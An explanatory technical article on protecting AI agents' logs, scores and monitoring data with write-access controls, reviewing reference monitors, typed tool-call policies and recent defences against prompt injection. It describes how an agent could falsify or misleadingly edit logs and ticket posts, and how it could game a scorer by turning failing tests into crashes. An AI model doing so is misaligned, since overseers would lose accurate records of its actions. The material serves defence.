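# Write-Access Controls for the Logs, Scores and Monitoring Data of AI Agents

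## The records at stake and the ways an agent can change them

Write-access controls are the rules that determine which programs may change which data, and the software that enforces those rules. For AI agents, their most delicate use is to protect the records by which people judge the agent: the log of its actions, the score it earned, and the data that automatic monitors read. An agent that can run commands on a computer can often reach these records, because they tend to be on the same machine or one network request away. To protect them, agent developers borrow several ideas that engineers worked out in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer.

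### What an agent is and what it leaves behind

A large language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when software around it turns some of that text into actions. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, use the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Tools are functions such as editing a file, sending a message or running a shell command. The software that runs the loop is the harness, also called the scaffolding or the runtime.

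The harness starts a list of messages with its standing instructions and the user's request, and sends the list to the model. The model returns output, which the harness appends to the list. If the output contains a tool call, the harness carries out the call, appends the result and sends the longer list back. The harness repeats this loop until the model signals that the task is finished or the loop reaches a set number of steps.

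Every request for an action passes through the harness, so the harness is the natural place to keep a log. But a shell command starts a program, and what that program does before it returns a result does not pass through the harness. The program runs with the permissions of an account on the machine. Through such a program, a model that outputs only text can change any file that the account can change, which may include the log.

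The log is the first of three kinds of oversight record. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, defines a transcript as the complete record of an attempt at a task, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. The harness usually writes it. Engineers read it to find out why a run failed, and investigators read it after an incident, when it may be the only account they have. Pirch and colleagues recommend that it also cover permission checks, credential use, changes to the agent's memory and network requests. They note that most agents keep a plain log file that tools can overwrite. If the agent can write to that file, investigators may reconstruct a run that never took place. A missing entry is probably worse than a false one, because investigators can detect a false entry if it contradicts other evidence.

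Scores are the second kind of record. A scorer turns the agent's work into a number or a verdict. It may be a test suite, another model working from a written rubric, or a person. Its output becomes the reward record, which a benchmark publishes or a training process uses. A false score in a benchmark misleads readers of the result. A false score in training does more damage, because training reinforces whatever behaviour earned the reward, so one successful act of tampering can make further tampering more likely.

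The third kind of store holds the data that monitors use. A monitor is a program that watches runs and raises an alarm or blocks an action. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes one built around an inexpensive gate with fixed rules. The gate examines the agent's pending action and the earlier trace, and passes only selected actions to a language model for a closer audit. Some rules concern sequences, such as a colleague's request followed by a destructive operation. If the agent could alter the earlier trace, the gate would assess the pending action against a false history, and the action might go ahead within seconds. Monitoring stores also tend to take in material from elsewhere, such as approvals, alerts and support tickets, so they have many legitimate writers, and it is harder to restrict write access to them than to a score.

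### Permissions and the component that checks them

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of the Air Force panel, divides a computer system into subjects and objects. Subjects are users, running programs and anything else that can access something. Objects are the things they can access, such as files, devices and other programs. A permission allows a subject to perform a particular operation on an object, so a program may be allowed to read a file but not write to it. The access matrix is a table of these permissions, with a row for each subject and a column for each object.

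The system's designer decides how many permissions to put in the table. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 overview by Saltzer and Schroeder, lists eight design principles. The best known is least privilege, which means that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. Another is that the default should be no access, with permissions added for a reason. A forgotten permission then quickly shows up as a refusal, while a forgotten prohibition in a system that allows access by default can go unnoticed for years.

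To enforce the table, Anderson calls for a reference monitor, a component that checks every access against it. The mechanism that implements the monitor must be tamper-proof, must be invoked every time, and must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know whether it meets the first two requirements. His example of failure was a Honeywell machine whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory but stopped checking whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf. Counting the operating system as part of the checking mechanism would not have met the third requirement, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

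Agent harnesses can have the same weakness. In many of the open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the model's interface, tools, memory and file access all share one zone of trust, with no separate component underneath to refuse a request. Instructing the model to leave the log alone is not the same as setting an access permission, because no mechanism checks whether the model complies.

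Reading and writing are separate permissions, and integrity (the property that only those entitled to change data have changed it, and only in proper ways) depends on who can write. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), where one agent revises the harness of another, the revising agent may read the expected answers and validation scores but can write only to the harness and its own workbench. Write access can be narrowed further with append-only storage, which lets a program add entries at the end but not change or delete earlier ones. Linux offers this as a file attribute. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* places an append-only store in an isolated environment, where the agent's side can send events in but agents can neither read nor modify what is already there. Append-only storage protects existing entries but does not ensure that new ones are true.

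All of these measures prevent changes, but an alternative is to allow a change and make sure that somebody notices it. Saltzer and Schroeder compare this to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can get at the papers but the damage to the cabinet reveals the theft. They were wary of the idea for computers, where a break-in leaves no physical damage and a clever attacker can also undo the stored signs of tampering. Detection therefore depends on evidence that the attacker cannot reach. Hash chains, which are logs in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before, are meant to provide it. Even when detection works, it only shows that a record is bad, and the true one may be lost. This is tolerable for a benchmark, where the run can be discarded, but it is little help to a monitor that has to decide immediately whether to block a deletion.

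### A coding agent in a container

A company might use a coding agent to fix bugs in its software. The agent's commands run in a container, a closed-off environment with its own files and processes, which holds a workspace with the company's code. The tests for the repair arrive only after the agent's turn ends, when the scorer copies the workspace, runs the tests and writes the verdict to a results file outside the container. Copying the workspace is the declared handoff, the only point at which the agent's work may pass to the scorer. The harness sends an entry to a log service for every tool call. The service also accepts entries from programs in the container, including those the agent started, because engineers want those messages for debugging. People describe bugs in a ticket system, where the agent also posts its progress. A monitor reads the log and the tickets to check that the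 agent's actions match what somebody asked for.

With sensible settings, the access matrix while the agent works and during scoring would look like this:

| Subject | Workspace | Test suite | Results file | Log | Ticket system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's commands | read, write | none | none | append, through the log service | read; post; edit own posts |
| Harness | read | none | none | append, through the log service | none |
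| Scorer | read a copy | read, run | write | append, through the log service | none |
| Monitor | none | none | read | read | read |
| Engineers | read, write | read, write | read | read | read; post; edit own posts |

Real set-ups partly resemble this. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guideline for writing such tests, warns that an agent can generally access anything built into its container, so the tests are added just before they run. *sudo L7* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, copies in its grading rubric after the agent's turn and, before grading, stops any processes the agent has left running.

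### Three routes to a false record

Suppose the results file contains a pass for a repair that does not work. The agent could have caused this in three different ways.

The agent may simply have had permission to change the record. In a careless set-up, the results file is in the workspace, or the agent's commands run under the administrator's account, and the agent overwrites the verdict. No software has malfunctioned, and the remedy is to correct the access matrix. However, *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* favors giving agents administrator rights, because struggling with permissions makes a task hard for uninteresting reasons. It acknowledges that these rights make it easier to earn a score without doing the work.

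The write is an exploit if the matrix forbade it but a flaw in the container software, the operating system or the log service let it through. The guarantee has then failed in the ordinary sense, and the remedy is to repair the flaw and, in the long run, to keep the checking component small.

The remaining route is to make a record misleading without breaking any access rule. The agent submits its work at the declared handoff, and something in that work leads the scorer, which is authorized to write to the results file, to record a pass that the code did not earn. The other records can be made misleading in the same way. A program that the agent started can send the log service an entry reporting successful tests when no tests ran, and the service appends it correctly. The agent can also edit its own post in the ticket system so that an action it has already taken appears to have been part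 of the plan. In each case the agent uses a permitted channel, an interface it has authority to use, so the reference monitor checks every write and has no grounds to refuse it.

An agent can put a false statement in a record without being dishonest. In an example from Anthropic, a booking agent's transcript ends with the agent saying it has booked a flight, but the airline's database may hold no reservation. In that case, the transcript is an accurate, unaltered record of a false statement, and locking the file would have preserved that statement.

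*sudo L7* defends against each route differently. Its verifier reads the grade from the grader's own output instead of a file the agent could modify, so direct write permission does not let the agent change the grade. The verifier also compares the grader program's fingerprint with that of the published release, which would reveal a substitution however it was made. Other safeguards cover material the agent is allowed to submit. The step that captures the agent's changes does not rely on the workspace's version-control settings, because the agent can edit them. The grader ignores instruction files left in the workspace, and it receives test output inside markers so that text in the output cannot pass for grading instructions. Designing these last safeguards requires knowing how the scorer interprets what it receives, which an access matrix does not show.

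Write restrictions protect only partly against this third route. If the access matrix is correct and the reference monitor is sound, they establish which subject wrote each entry and by what operation. Whether the entry is true still depends on what an authorized writer does with material that came from the agent.

### Who the adversary is

The answer also depends on whom the defender distrusts. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, sets ordinary software vulnerabilities aside and distinguishes several risks that come from the model. One is hostile data, as in indirect prompt injection, where an outsider plants text in a web page or message and the agent treats it as an instruction. Another is an uncompromised model whose behaviour still threatens integrity, for instance because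 it meets its objective as literally stated but defeats the purpose. NIST says in its announcement that models may do harm "even in the absence of adversarial inputs".

In the coding example, an outside attacker might plant instructions in a ticket. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a ticket system is both something the agent needs permission to use and a source of untrusted text. The harness can defend against such an attacker by tracking where each piece of text came from and refusing writes that outside text has prompted. The agent's own reports also keep some value as evidence when the attacker is an outsider, at least for runs in which no hostile text reached the agent.

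Tracing the origin of text does not help if the agent itself is the untrusted party, because there may be no outside text to trace. Everything the agent hands over is suspect, including the notes it sends to the log. The defender needs a record written by something the agent does not control, and a scorer that ignores the agent's claims about its own work. Anderson made a similar distinction between penetration from outside, which a barrier around the system can stop, and a malicious user who already has legitimate access. The analogy is imperfect because a training process that rewards high scores can favour tampering without the model intending or planning it.

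Write-access controls that stop the agent also stop an outsider who works only through it, because a hijacked agent has only the agent's permissions. This is a good reason to design for the harder case, as Pirch and colleagues do by treating the model as completely untrusted even though they assume the attacker is an outsider. By contrast, even a perfect filter on incoming text would not stop tampering that begins with the model. Controls on the agent do not stop every outsider either, because someone with an account in the ticket system can post a false approval there without involving the agent.

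## Typed write restrictions at the tool boundary

In the 1970s, the computer scientist Kenneth Biba proposed a model that gives programs and data an integrity level according to how far people trust them, and forbids low-level data from influencing high-level data. For an agent, the practical place to enforce such a rule is the tool boundary, where the harness has received a tool call from the model but has not yet carried it out. The call has a fixed structure, consisting of a tool name and a set of arguments, so ordinary code can check it without interpreting the model's prose. This code can also draw finer distinctions than an access matrix. The coding agent's matrix records only that the agent's commands may append to the log, but a typed write restriction can specify which kind of entry they may append.

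### From a label to a decision

Enforcement starts when data enters the model's context, the text the model receives at each step. The harness labels the data by its origin, regardless of its wording. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) ranks five origins from lowest to highest: providers' descriptions of their tools, output from untrusted tools, output from trusted tools, the user's messages, and the operator's system instructions. In the coding example, a ticket that began "approved by the security team" would still enter as untrusted tool output.

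The harness then has to track the label as the agent works. Under the low-water-mark rule, anything derived from several sources takes the lowest of their levels, so a summary written from a ticket and the company's coding rules has only the ticket's level. But nobody can see which parts of its context a language model used for a particular sentence, so a cautious design treats every sentence as if it drew on all of them. FIDES, as Girrens and Wang describe it in *SPA* (2026), keeps a single label for everything the planning model has seen and checks each tool call against it. After such an agent reads one ticket, everything it proposes has low integrity.

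A strict policy would then block much of the work people want done. Girrens and Wang measured this effect in their own system, which fixes a complete plan before any tool runs and traces labels through the plan. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks in which some tool outputs contain planted instructions. With the label checks on, no attack succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because legitimate tasks often require actions that depend on outside data.

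Labeling each value separately allows finer control than giving the whole context one label. In CaMeL, one model turns the user's request into code before any tool output arrives, and a second model reads the untrusted output. CaMeL also records each value's source and permitted readers and checks them against the tools' policies.

In the last step, deterministic code allows the call, refuses it, or holds it until a person decides. The code gives the same answer whenever the call and the stored state are the same. An approval should cover one exact call and expire once used. Otherwise an agent could get approval for a harmless write and use it for a different one.

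### A policy for the coding agent

For the coding agent in its container, a typed policy might look like this. Anything it does not list is refused.

| Resource type | Permitted operation | Caller | Request from anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source file in the workspace | create, replace, delete | Agent's commands, engineers | refuse |
| Build configuration in the workspace | replace | Engineers | escalate to an engineer |
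| Tool-call entry in the log | append | Harness | refuse |
| Scoring entry in the log | append | Scorer | refuse |
| Program message in the log | append | Agent's commands | refuse |
| Verdict in the results file | append, once per run | Scorer | refuse |
| Post in the ticket system | create, edit own | Agent's commands, engineers | refuse |
| Approval in the ticket system | create | Engineers | refuse |

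The access matrix gave the harness, the scorer and the agent's commands the same right to append to the log. The typed policy sets write access separately for each kind of entry. A program that the agent started can still send a message reporting successful tests, but the log service stores it as a program message rather than a record of a tool call. The service must therefore identify each caller by something other callers cannot imitate, such as a key that the harness keeps outside the container. The monitor must also treat the two kinds of entry differently when it reads the log.

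Programs started by a shell command can change files without going through the harness, so file permissions inside the container also have to enforce the rule on build configuration.

### Authority for one field at a time

A single tool call often mixes values that deserve different amounts of trust. A test log may be a good source for the name of the file that failed, but it should not be used to determine whether somebody approved a change. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses the term "authority laundering" for cases where a value that should serve only as evidence selects or authorizes an action. Its design, CXI, therefore checks each field of a call separately.

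Fields that determine the tool, the target or the approval status are protected. Outside text can fill one of them only through a typed release, a value that trusted code has extracted, validated and tied to a single destination. A file path found in a ticket can become the path argument of an edit, but the same release cannot choose the tool or mark a change as approved. The agent may also quote the ticket in a comment, but the quotation keeps its untrusted label, so it still counts as outside text if another agent later reads the comment and acts on it.

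Patches, database queries and configuration files need different treatment because the receiving program interprets them. For a patch, CXI computes the exact change it would make to the repository, including the starting version, the paths, the old and new contents and the file permissions. A validator then authorizes only that change. The call itself must also be authorized, because otherwise text in a ticket could cause a second write or an unwanted retry even if each argument was acceptable.

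CXI brings these checks together in a fixed order:

1. It converts the proposed call into a standard form, the action manifest.
2. It checks the authority behind each protected field.
3. It checks that a validator has authorized the exact effect.
4. It looks for a permission that allows this call to happen now.
5. It uses up that permission in a ledger and receives a lease to execute.
6. It executes the call through the controlled tool.

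Any change to the call after validation alters the manifest's fingerprint, and the call fails.

Santos-Grueiro conditionally guarantees that every call that passes has authority for its fields, its effect and its occurrence. The guarantee holds only if the policy classifies fields correctly, the validators refuse when in doubt, the labels capture every influence, the host software is trustworthy and tools cannot be reached by another route. The main text gives no formal proof, so the support is experimental. In 400 episodes with coding agents, no unauthorized field, effect or call got through, and the agents safely completed 231 tasks. Of the other episodes, 73 failed because the output could not be parsed, 61 failed because no validator had authorized the effect, and 35 ran with full authorization but did not solve the task. A further 720 AgentDojo episodes also let nothing unauthorized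 through, though only 204 calls went through the complete check.

In one adversarial set, 196 of the models' 300 proposed calls put an unauthorized value in a protected field. Checking the format of a call is not enough to prevent unauthorized execution. In another comparison, of 192 constructed cases, a check of names and data types alone allowed it every time, while CXI never allowed it.

These zeros cover only the tools that the gate controls, so they would not reveal a route around it. They also depend on a policy that takes a lot of work to get right. When Santos-Grueiro audited the policies for 24 tools, the first pass found 18 faults, nine of them severe, including payloads that nobody had classified as capable of causing effects. A smaller audit is more relevant to scores. All 40 of its tasks passed the gate, but 11 needed further review, for reasons such as missing regression tests.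 CXI can establish that the submitted patch is the one a validator authorized, but the scorer has to determine whether the patch repairs the bug.

### Labels that survive storage

Agents increasingly keep notes between sessions, and the origin of a note can become unclear. For example, an agent may summarize a hostile ticket in its own words and store the summary, which weeks later looks like the agent's own conclusion. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) points out that untrusted content can also gain unearned trust when a trusted tool repeats it or when several planted items appear to confirm one another. Defences that judge a note by its wording, or by a recorded link to its source, can fail in these cases because both the wording and the link change.

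Louck's design fixes an item's authority when the memory system writes the item. Content from the user or a trusted tool may justify an action, the agent's own notes may inform but not justify one, and untrusted content may do neither. Anything derived from untrusted content stays untrusted, including the output of a trusted tool that received untrusted input. An action based on such content can proceed only if at least two independent trusted sources support the value in question, or if the user authorizes that exact action with a single-use token. The system appends every verdict to a hash chain.

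Louck modelled the design in TLA+, a language for describing a system as states and transitions, and used a checking program to visit every state the model can reach. The program found a path to a forbidden action when the gate decided by wording or by a changeable link, and also when labels were not bound at write time. With the full design, it found none in 3,270 reachable states. The model is small, with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two supporting sources. To extend the result, Louck had the program check that no single step from a state that satisfies the safety condition can break it. Louck says the argument that this holds for any number of slots and sessions was done by hand.

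These restrictions depend on labels being correct when written. The system labels content according to the channel on which it arrives, so the channel must be authenticated. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, its output receives a trusted label. Requiring two independent sources limits the damage where that rule applies, but it does not correct the label.

The experiments covered eight models and five kinds of defence. Attacks that laundered the origin of a memory succeeded in 68% of runs without a defence and in 47% against a defence that followed recorded links. Against Louck's design, none of the 192 attempts on each of the three routes succeeded, which puts the statistical upper bound on the success rate at about 2% per route. Every legitimate action with proper support went ahead, while those without it needed the user's confirmation. Louck also reproduced four published attacks,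 which succeeded in 38.2% of runs against an undefended agent and in none of 1,152 against the new design.

This clean result is less surprising than it looks because the gate relies on labels, which the test harness assigned correctly. The experiments therefore mainly confirm that the software follows its rule. They provide little evidence of how often a real deployment would mislabel something.

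In an ablation, Louck removed parts of the design in turn. Without the binding to origin, attacks succeeded as often as with no defence. Without the route for raising authority, attacks still failed, but task completion fell from 96% to 77%. Removing the hash-chained log changed neither attack success nor task completion. The log lets people audit the gate's decisions afterwards but plays no part in making them.

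A monitor that reads such a memory would need an additional rule. Louck's design blocks consequential actions based on untrusted content but lets that content affect ordinary answers, which it shows with their origin. A monitor's finding that all is well could count as an ordinary answer, so the defender would have to classify it as a consequential action for the restriction to protect it.

### Permissions that run out

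Labels and field checks apply to one call at a time, but some restrictions apply to a whole run. For example, the scorer should get only one attempt to write a verdict, even if that attempt fails. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for such restrictions, in which each permission names an action, a resource, the allowed arguments and a quota. A call must be covered by two separate lists, one of what the user permits and one of the most that the application permits.

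The main example is an agent that may send Alice the public part of a private report once. The policy requires the text to come from a designated function that removes private fields, and the address to come from a designated directory. The agent refers to stored results by handles instead of retyping them, so the monitor can look up which call produced each argument. The monitor checks the text's label, its producer, the recipient and the remaining quota on both lists. It then deducts the send from the quota before the mail tool runs, and does not restore the quota if the tool fails.

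The rule about producers would be useful for logs. In the coding example, a policy could require that a test report's result field contain a stored output of the test tool. Agenra would then refuse identical text from any other producer, including the agent itself. However, the rule covers only the immediate producer. In the report example, an agent could run the designated function on the wrong document and send the result, until Shivakumar and colleagues added a second rule about the function's input. A test report could mislead in the same way if the test tool ran on something other than the submitted code.

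Quotas also make it risky to revise a policy. Suppose an agent may delete files A and B once each, and the policy lists the permission for B before the one for A. An engineer then widens the first permission to cover both files. The monitor uses the first permission that fits, so if the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B. The agent can also now delete A twice, once under each permission, which the original policy prohibited.

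Agenra's core is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs about programs. Shivakumar and colleagues prove that certain revisions preserve every sequence of calls that the old policy allowed, that an argument passing a producer rule came from the declared producer, and that no permission exceeds its quota. The proofs assume that calls run one at a time and that the application declares all the data a tool uses. The proof about revisions also assumes that services return the same results under both policies. The proofs do not cover the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to the core, so that code has to be trusted.

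The researchers tested the checks on 51 revisions they wrote themselves. The checks certified all 21 revisions that preserved the old workflows and none of the 30 that did not. Preserving the old workflows does not guarantee that a revision is safe. For example, raising the quota for sending the report from one to two preserved every old workflow but also allowed a second send.

The trials with live agents provide less evidence about security. Fixed attacks induced an unguarded Qwen model to send the private report in 15 of 20 runs. Agenra reduced this to zero, but so did a simpler guard that the researchers wrote by hand. In trials with Claude models on GitHub tasks, no attack succeeded even without a guard. These trials predated the producer rule. When the researchers replayed the recorded calls against the policy without that rule, the verified core enforced the policy correctly, but the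 policy was incomplete and admitted five calls that the handwritten guard refused.

### The adaptive evaluation of June 2026

Most of the evidence for these out-of-band defences, which control the agent's actions from outside the model, comes from attacks that were fixed in advance. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a weak test. Earlier defences, which trained the model or filtered its input, had also done well against fixed attacks. When researchers designed attacks for each of twelve such defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

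Their checklist comes from Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. The monitor must check every relevant action, the agent must not be able to tamper with it, and people must be able to verify it. They count a side channel as a failure of the first requirement, and they think a policy written by a language model makes the third harder to meet.

The three designs above meet these requirements unevenly. All of them assume complete mediation, which is hard to achieve when the agent has a shell in a container. Tamper-resistance depends on where the monitor runs. Agenra's boundary relies on object identity within a Python process. This does not isolate arbitrary Python code, so code written by the agent would have to run outside that process. Agenra's proofs make it the most verifiable of the three. Louck supplements the small model with exhaustive checks of the actual monitor in 120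 configurations. CXI relies on many validators, each of which needs its own tests.

Narisetty and colleagues work for a security vendor, LaunchSafe, and their results have not been peer reviewed. They tested only Progent, a system that checks each tool call's name and arguments against a list of permissions. The agent was a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, working on three groups of AgentDojo tasks, and they ran the study three times. On average, 25.8% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 4.2% succeeded with Progent. An attack written to get around Progent did no better, succeeding in 2.6% of cases.

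The defence reduced task completion under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task. The security result is also narrower than the averages suggest, because one of the three task groups had no successful attacks even without a defence. The researchers suspect that their adaptive attack was weak, because wording meant to make a malicious step look routine may also have made the agent less inclined to carry it out. They did not test computer-optimized attacks or attacks that use only actions the agent is already authorized to take. The second omission matters more for oversight records, because an access policy permits those actions.

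### When the agent is the untrusted party

These systems mostly defend an agent against hostile text. Girrens and Wang explicitly exclude failures of the model's own alignment. Santos-Grueiro assumes the attacker controls what the agent reads but not the model's weights, and Louck's attacker likewise works through untrusted content. A defender who distrusts the agent itself therefore needs to re-examine whether each guarantee still holds.

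Restrictions that do not depend on why the agent made a call carry over best from planted instructions to tendencies acquired in training. If only the scorer can write a verdict, the agent's attempt to write one fails in either case. Quotas and single-use approvals work the same way. Shivakumar and colleagues intend their monitor to block forbidden calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately, provided the agent cannot change the policy or issue approvals.

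CXI partly applies to agents with aims of their own. A protected field needs explicit authorization from trusted state or a typed release, and the model's own preference does not count. But where the policy accepts several values, such an agent may choose the worst of them. A validator may also authorize a patch meant to mislead the scorer, if the change stays within the permitted files and effects.

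Louck's guarantee carries over poorly to harm that originates with the agent. As published, the check collects the untrusted memories that support a value and allows the action if there are none, so a harmful value that the agent came up with by itself would pass. Plan-first systems such as CaMeL have a related weakness. Their plan deserves trust because the planning model has seen no hostile text, which is no reassurance if the planning model itself is the source of the harm.

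One remedy is to label the model itself. *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as a source of the lowest authority, so everything it writes starts at that level and only the owner can raise it. A security-relevant argument must trace back to a source with more authority, which rules out values the model invented as well as values from a hostile page. This is probably the right starting point for oversight records, but Hu and colleagues have not yet implemented the design or measured how often the owner would have to approve something. They also acknowledge that the model could still make a bad call using values with enough authority.

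Escalation becomes less reliable too. Narisetty and colleagues warn that frequent approval requests tire people out, and an untrusted agent partly controls how many it makes and how it explains them. Chinaei points out that a refusal can reveal that something exists and is protected, and proposes that the monitor record refused calls and treat the next call as possibly influenced by them. When an agent is under suspicion, the record of refusals is also useful evidence, so it should be kept with the other records that the agent cannot write.

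### Policies and labels written by a model

Deterministic enforcement loses much of its value if a language model decides what to enforce. Progent's gate is ordinary code, but a model writes its policy and can widen it during a run in response to what tools return. Narisetty and colleagues aimed their adaptive attack at this policy-writing component and used the same Qwen model as both agent and policy writer. The attack's low success rate is encouraging about outside attackers, but it does not show what would happen if the agent's own model tended towards the forbidden action. The model could then write a policy that allows the action, and the gate would correctly enforce it.

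Labeling errors are harder to notice because the gate cannot detect them, and a single mistake at the source spreads to everything derived from it. If a user pastes text from a web page into a request, for example, that text receives the user's level of trust. According to Narisetty and colleagues, data with a forgotten label defaults to trusted in the deployed form of FIDES. A missing label should count as the lowest level of trust, as it does in Hu and colleagues' design, even though this leads to more refusals.

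Having a model assign labels by reading the content would bring back the problem that labels were meant to avoid. Louck tested a model that scored each memory for maliciousness, and varied the score at which the system blocked it. At the strictest setting, none of the laundered attacks or legitimate actions succeeded. At a setting that let all the legitimate actions through, 25.9% of the attacks succeeded. The test was small, with 81 attacks and 27 legitimate cases, but no setting came close to separating the attacks from the legitimate actions.

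A model can still help with the drafting. In CXI, it may suggest that a string in a log is a file path, and trusted code then decides whether to issue a release. A model could also draft an entire policy if engineers reviewed it before the run and the agent could not change it afterwards. People also make mistakes, such as the 18 faults in the CXI policies and the missing producer rule in Agenra. But a fixed policy does not change in response to the agent's behaviour during a run, and engineers can test it against recorded calls. Shivakumar and colleagues used such a test to confirm that their added rule closed the gap.

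## Why a permitted write can still corrupt a record

A typed policy can ensure that only the scorer writes the verdict, but the verdict still depends on what the agent submits. No policy can remove that dependence, because the score has to be based on the agent's work in order to measure it.

### What a scorer can guarantee

The score is V(x, c, d), where V is the scoring program, x is the agent's work, c is the configuration and d is the reference data. The configuration covers which tests to run, how to count them and what rubric a grading model follows. The reference data includes the expected answers.

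Noninterference, a very strict integrity property, means that nothing an untrusted party does can change trusted data. For the reward record, this would require V(x, c, d) = V(x′, c, d) for every pair of submissions x and x′, so a working repair and an empty file would get the same score.

The defender can realistically aim for a weaker property. Let a be everything the agent does during a run, and h(a) the part that passes through the declared handoff, so that x = h(a). The property is that if h(a) = h(a′), the two runs get the same stored score, whatever else the agent did. This holds if the agent cannot change c, d or the stored result, the scorer reads nothing else that the agent can change, and V always gives the same answer for the same input. Even then, V may give high scores to bad work.

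The guarantee can also fail without any change to the stored configuration c. Suppose the agent submits source code s and a settings file k, and the test program merges any settings file it finds beside the code with c. The scorer then runs under a mixture of c and k, so the agent has chosen part of the configuration. An audit of file permissions would find nothing wrong.

An agent can discover by accident that a record depends on something it is allowed to write. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), agents write files that a harness parses and scores. The paper lists parsers, metadata files and benchmark scripts among the mechanics an agent may discover through normal exploration. *BenchShield* (2026), which uses a formal model to check the integrity of benchmark scores, treats "the verifier is isolated" as too coarse a claim. It has benchmark authors decide details such as which files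 are deliverables and what role an ambiguous resource plays.

### An example with 40 tests

Suppose the coding agent's repair passes 30 of 40 tests, so its score is 30/40 = 0.75. The scorer drops crashed tests from the count, a rule its engineers added because tests sometimes crash when the machine runs out of memory. If the ten failing tests crash instead of returning wrong answers, the score becomes 30/30 = 1.0. The agent has made no forbidden write, and the scorer has recorded the 1.0 using its own write permission.

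In this case x carries part of c. The configuration should determine which tests count, but under this rule the submission does, because the submitted code affects which tests crash. With P passes and F ordinary failures, the score is P/(P + F), so turning any failure into a crash raises the score as long as at least one test passes. The agent does not have to intend this, since badly written code often crashes anyway, and training would reinforce the crashing.

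| Outcome of the 40 tests | Crashed tests dropped | Denominator fixed at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 pass, 10 fail | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 30 pass, 5 fail, 5 crash | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 30 pass, 10 crash | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2 pass, 38 crash | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 36 pass, 4 crash because of a machine fault | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Keeping the denominator at 40 solves this problem, because only more passes can then raise the score. The 40 has to come from the stored configuration. If the scorer counted the tests in the workspace, the submission could change the denominator again.

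In the last row of the table, a correct repair loses a tenth of its score because of a fault in the machine. Engineers can rerun the crashed tests on a fresh machine, but any rule that excuses a crash needs evidence of the cause from a source other than the submitted code.

Fixing the denominator still leaves the agent able to affect the numerator, the number of tests passed. A test has to run the submitted code, often in the same process that reports the result, so the program that reports a pass may be partly written by the agent. Using a separate process to compare the output with the expected answer would reduce this risk. Even then, a repair that handles only the 40 tested inputs would score 1.0, and only better tests can address that.

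### The confused deputy

The scorer in this example has authority that the agent lacks, and it uses that authority on material from the agent. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an early case of this arrangement going wrong at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates users' code into a form the machine can run, let users name a file to receive debugging output. The operators had also allowed the compiler to write to any file in a system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. That directory also held the billing file. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the billing information.

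Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from both the user and the operators but could not specify which it was using for a particular write. Checking for forbidden file names would not have solved the problem, because someone would have had to update the compiler for every new sensitive file, and some users had legitimate reasons to send output to that directory. The engineers added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they included fourteen logical operators.

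Hardy's answer was to use capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and carry permission to use it. The operators would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file and nothing else in the directory. Users would supply a capability for their output file instead of a name, and they could supply only one that they held. The compiler would then be unable to write debugging output over the billing file.

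Capabilities would help a scorer in the same way if a submission could name the place where a report should go. They do not help with the 40 tests, where the scorer writes to the correct place and the agent influences only the value. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities cannot prevent every attack of this kind. Under their definition, a program is free of such attacks if, for every protected location, the attacker either cannot influence the final value or could have written that value directly. In one of their counterexamples, which they call a value attack, a trusted program copies a number from a location the attacker can write to into one the attacker cannot. In another, which has the same structure as a pass-or-fail verdict, a trusted program writes 41 or 42 depending on a true-or-false value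 that the attacker has set.

Rajani and colleagues also studied provenance tracking, which applies the low-water-mark rule to every value and counts influence through branches in the program. They prove that this stops every confused-deputy attack in their small programming language. It would also stop every score, because untrusted input necessarily influences a score. To allow such cases, they let a programmer mark part of a program as endorsed, meaning that it intentionally acts on untrusted input. Their example is the compiler's bill, which properly depends on the size of the user's program. But their definition exempts endorsed parts, and a scorer would have to be endorsed, so the theorem gives no assurance about how the scorer turns a submission into a score.

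*DelegateGuard* (2026), which ties an agent's capabilities to a stated purpose, proves a similar result for secrets. A monitor that ignores the content and quantity of data cannot prevent leaks to a destination that is both authorized and visible to outsiders. The design therefore combines capabilities with content monitoring.

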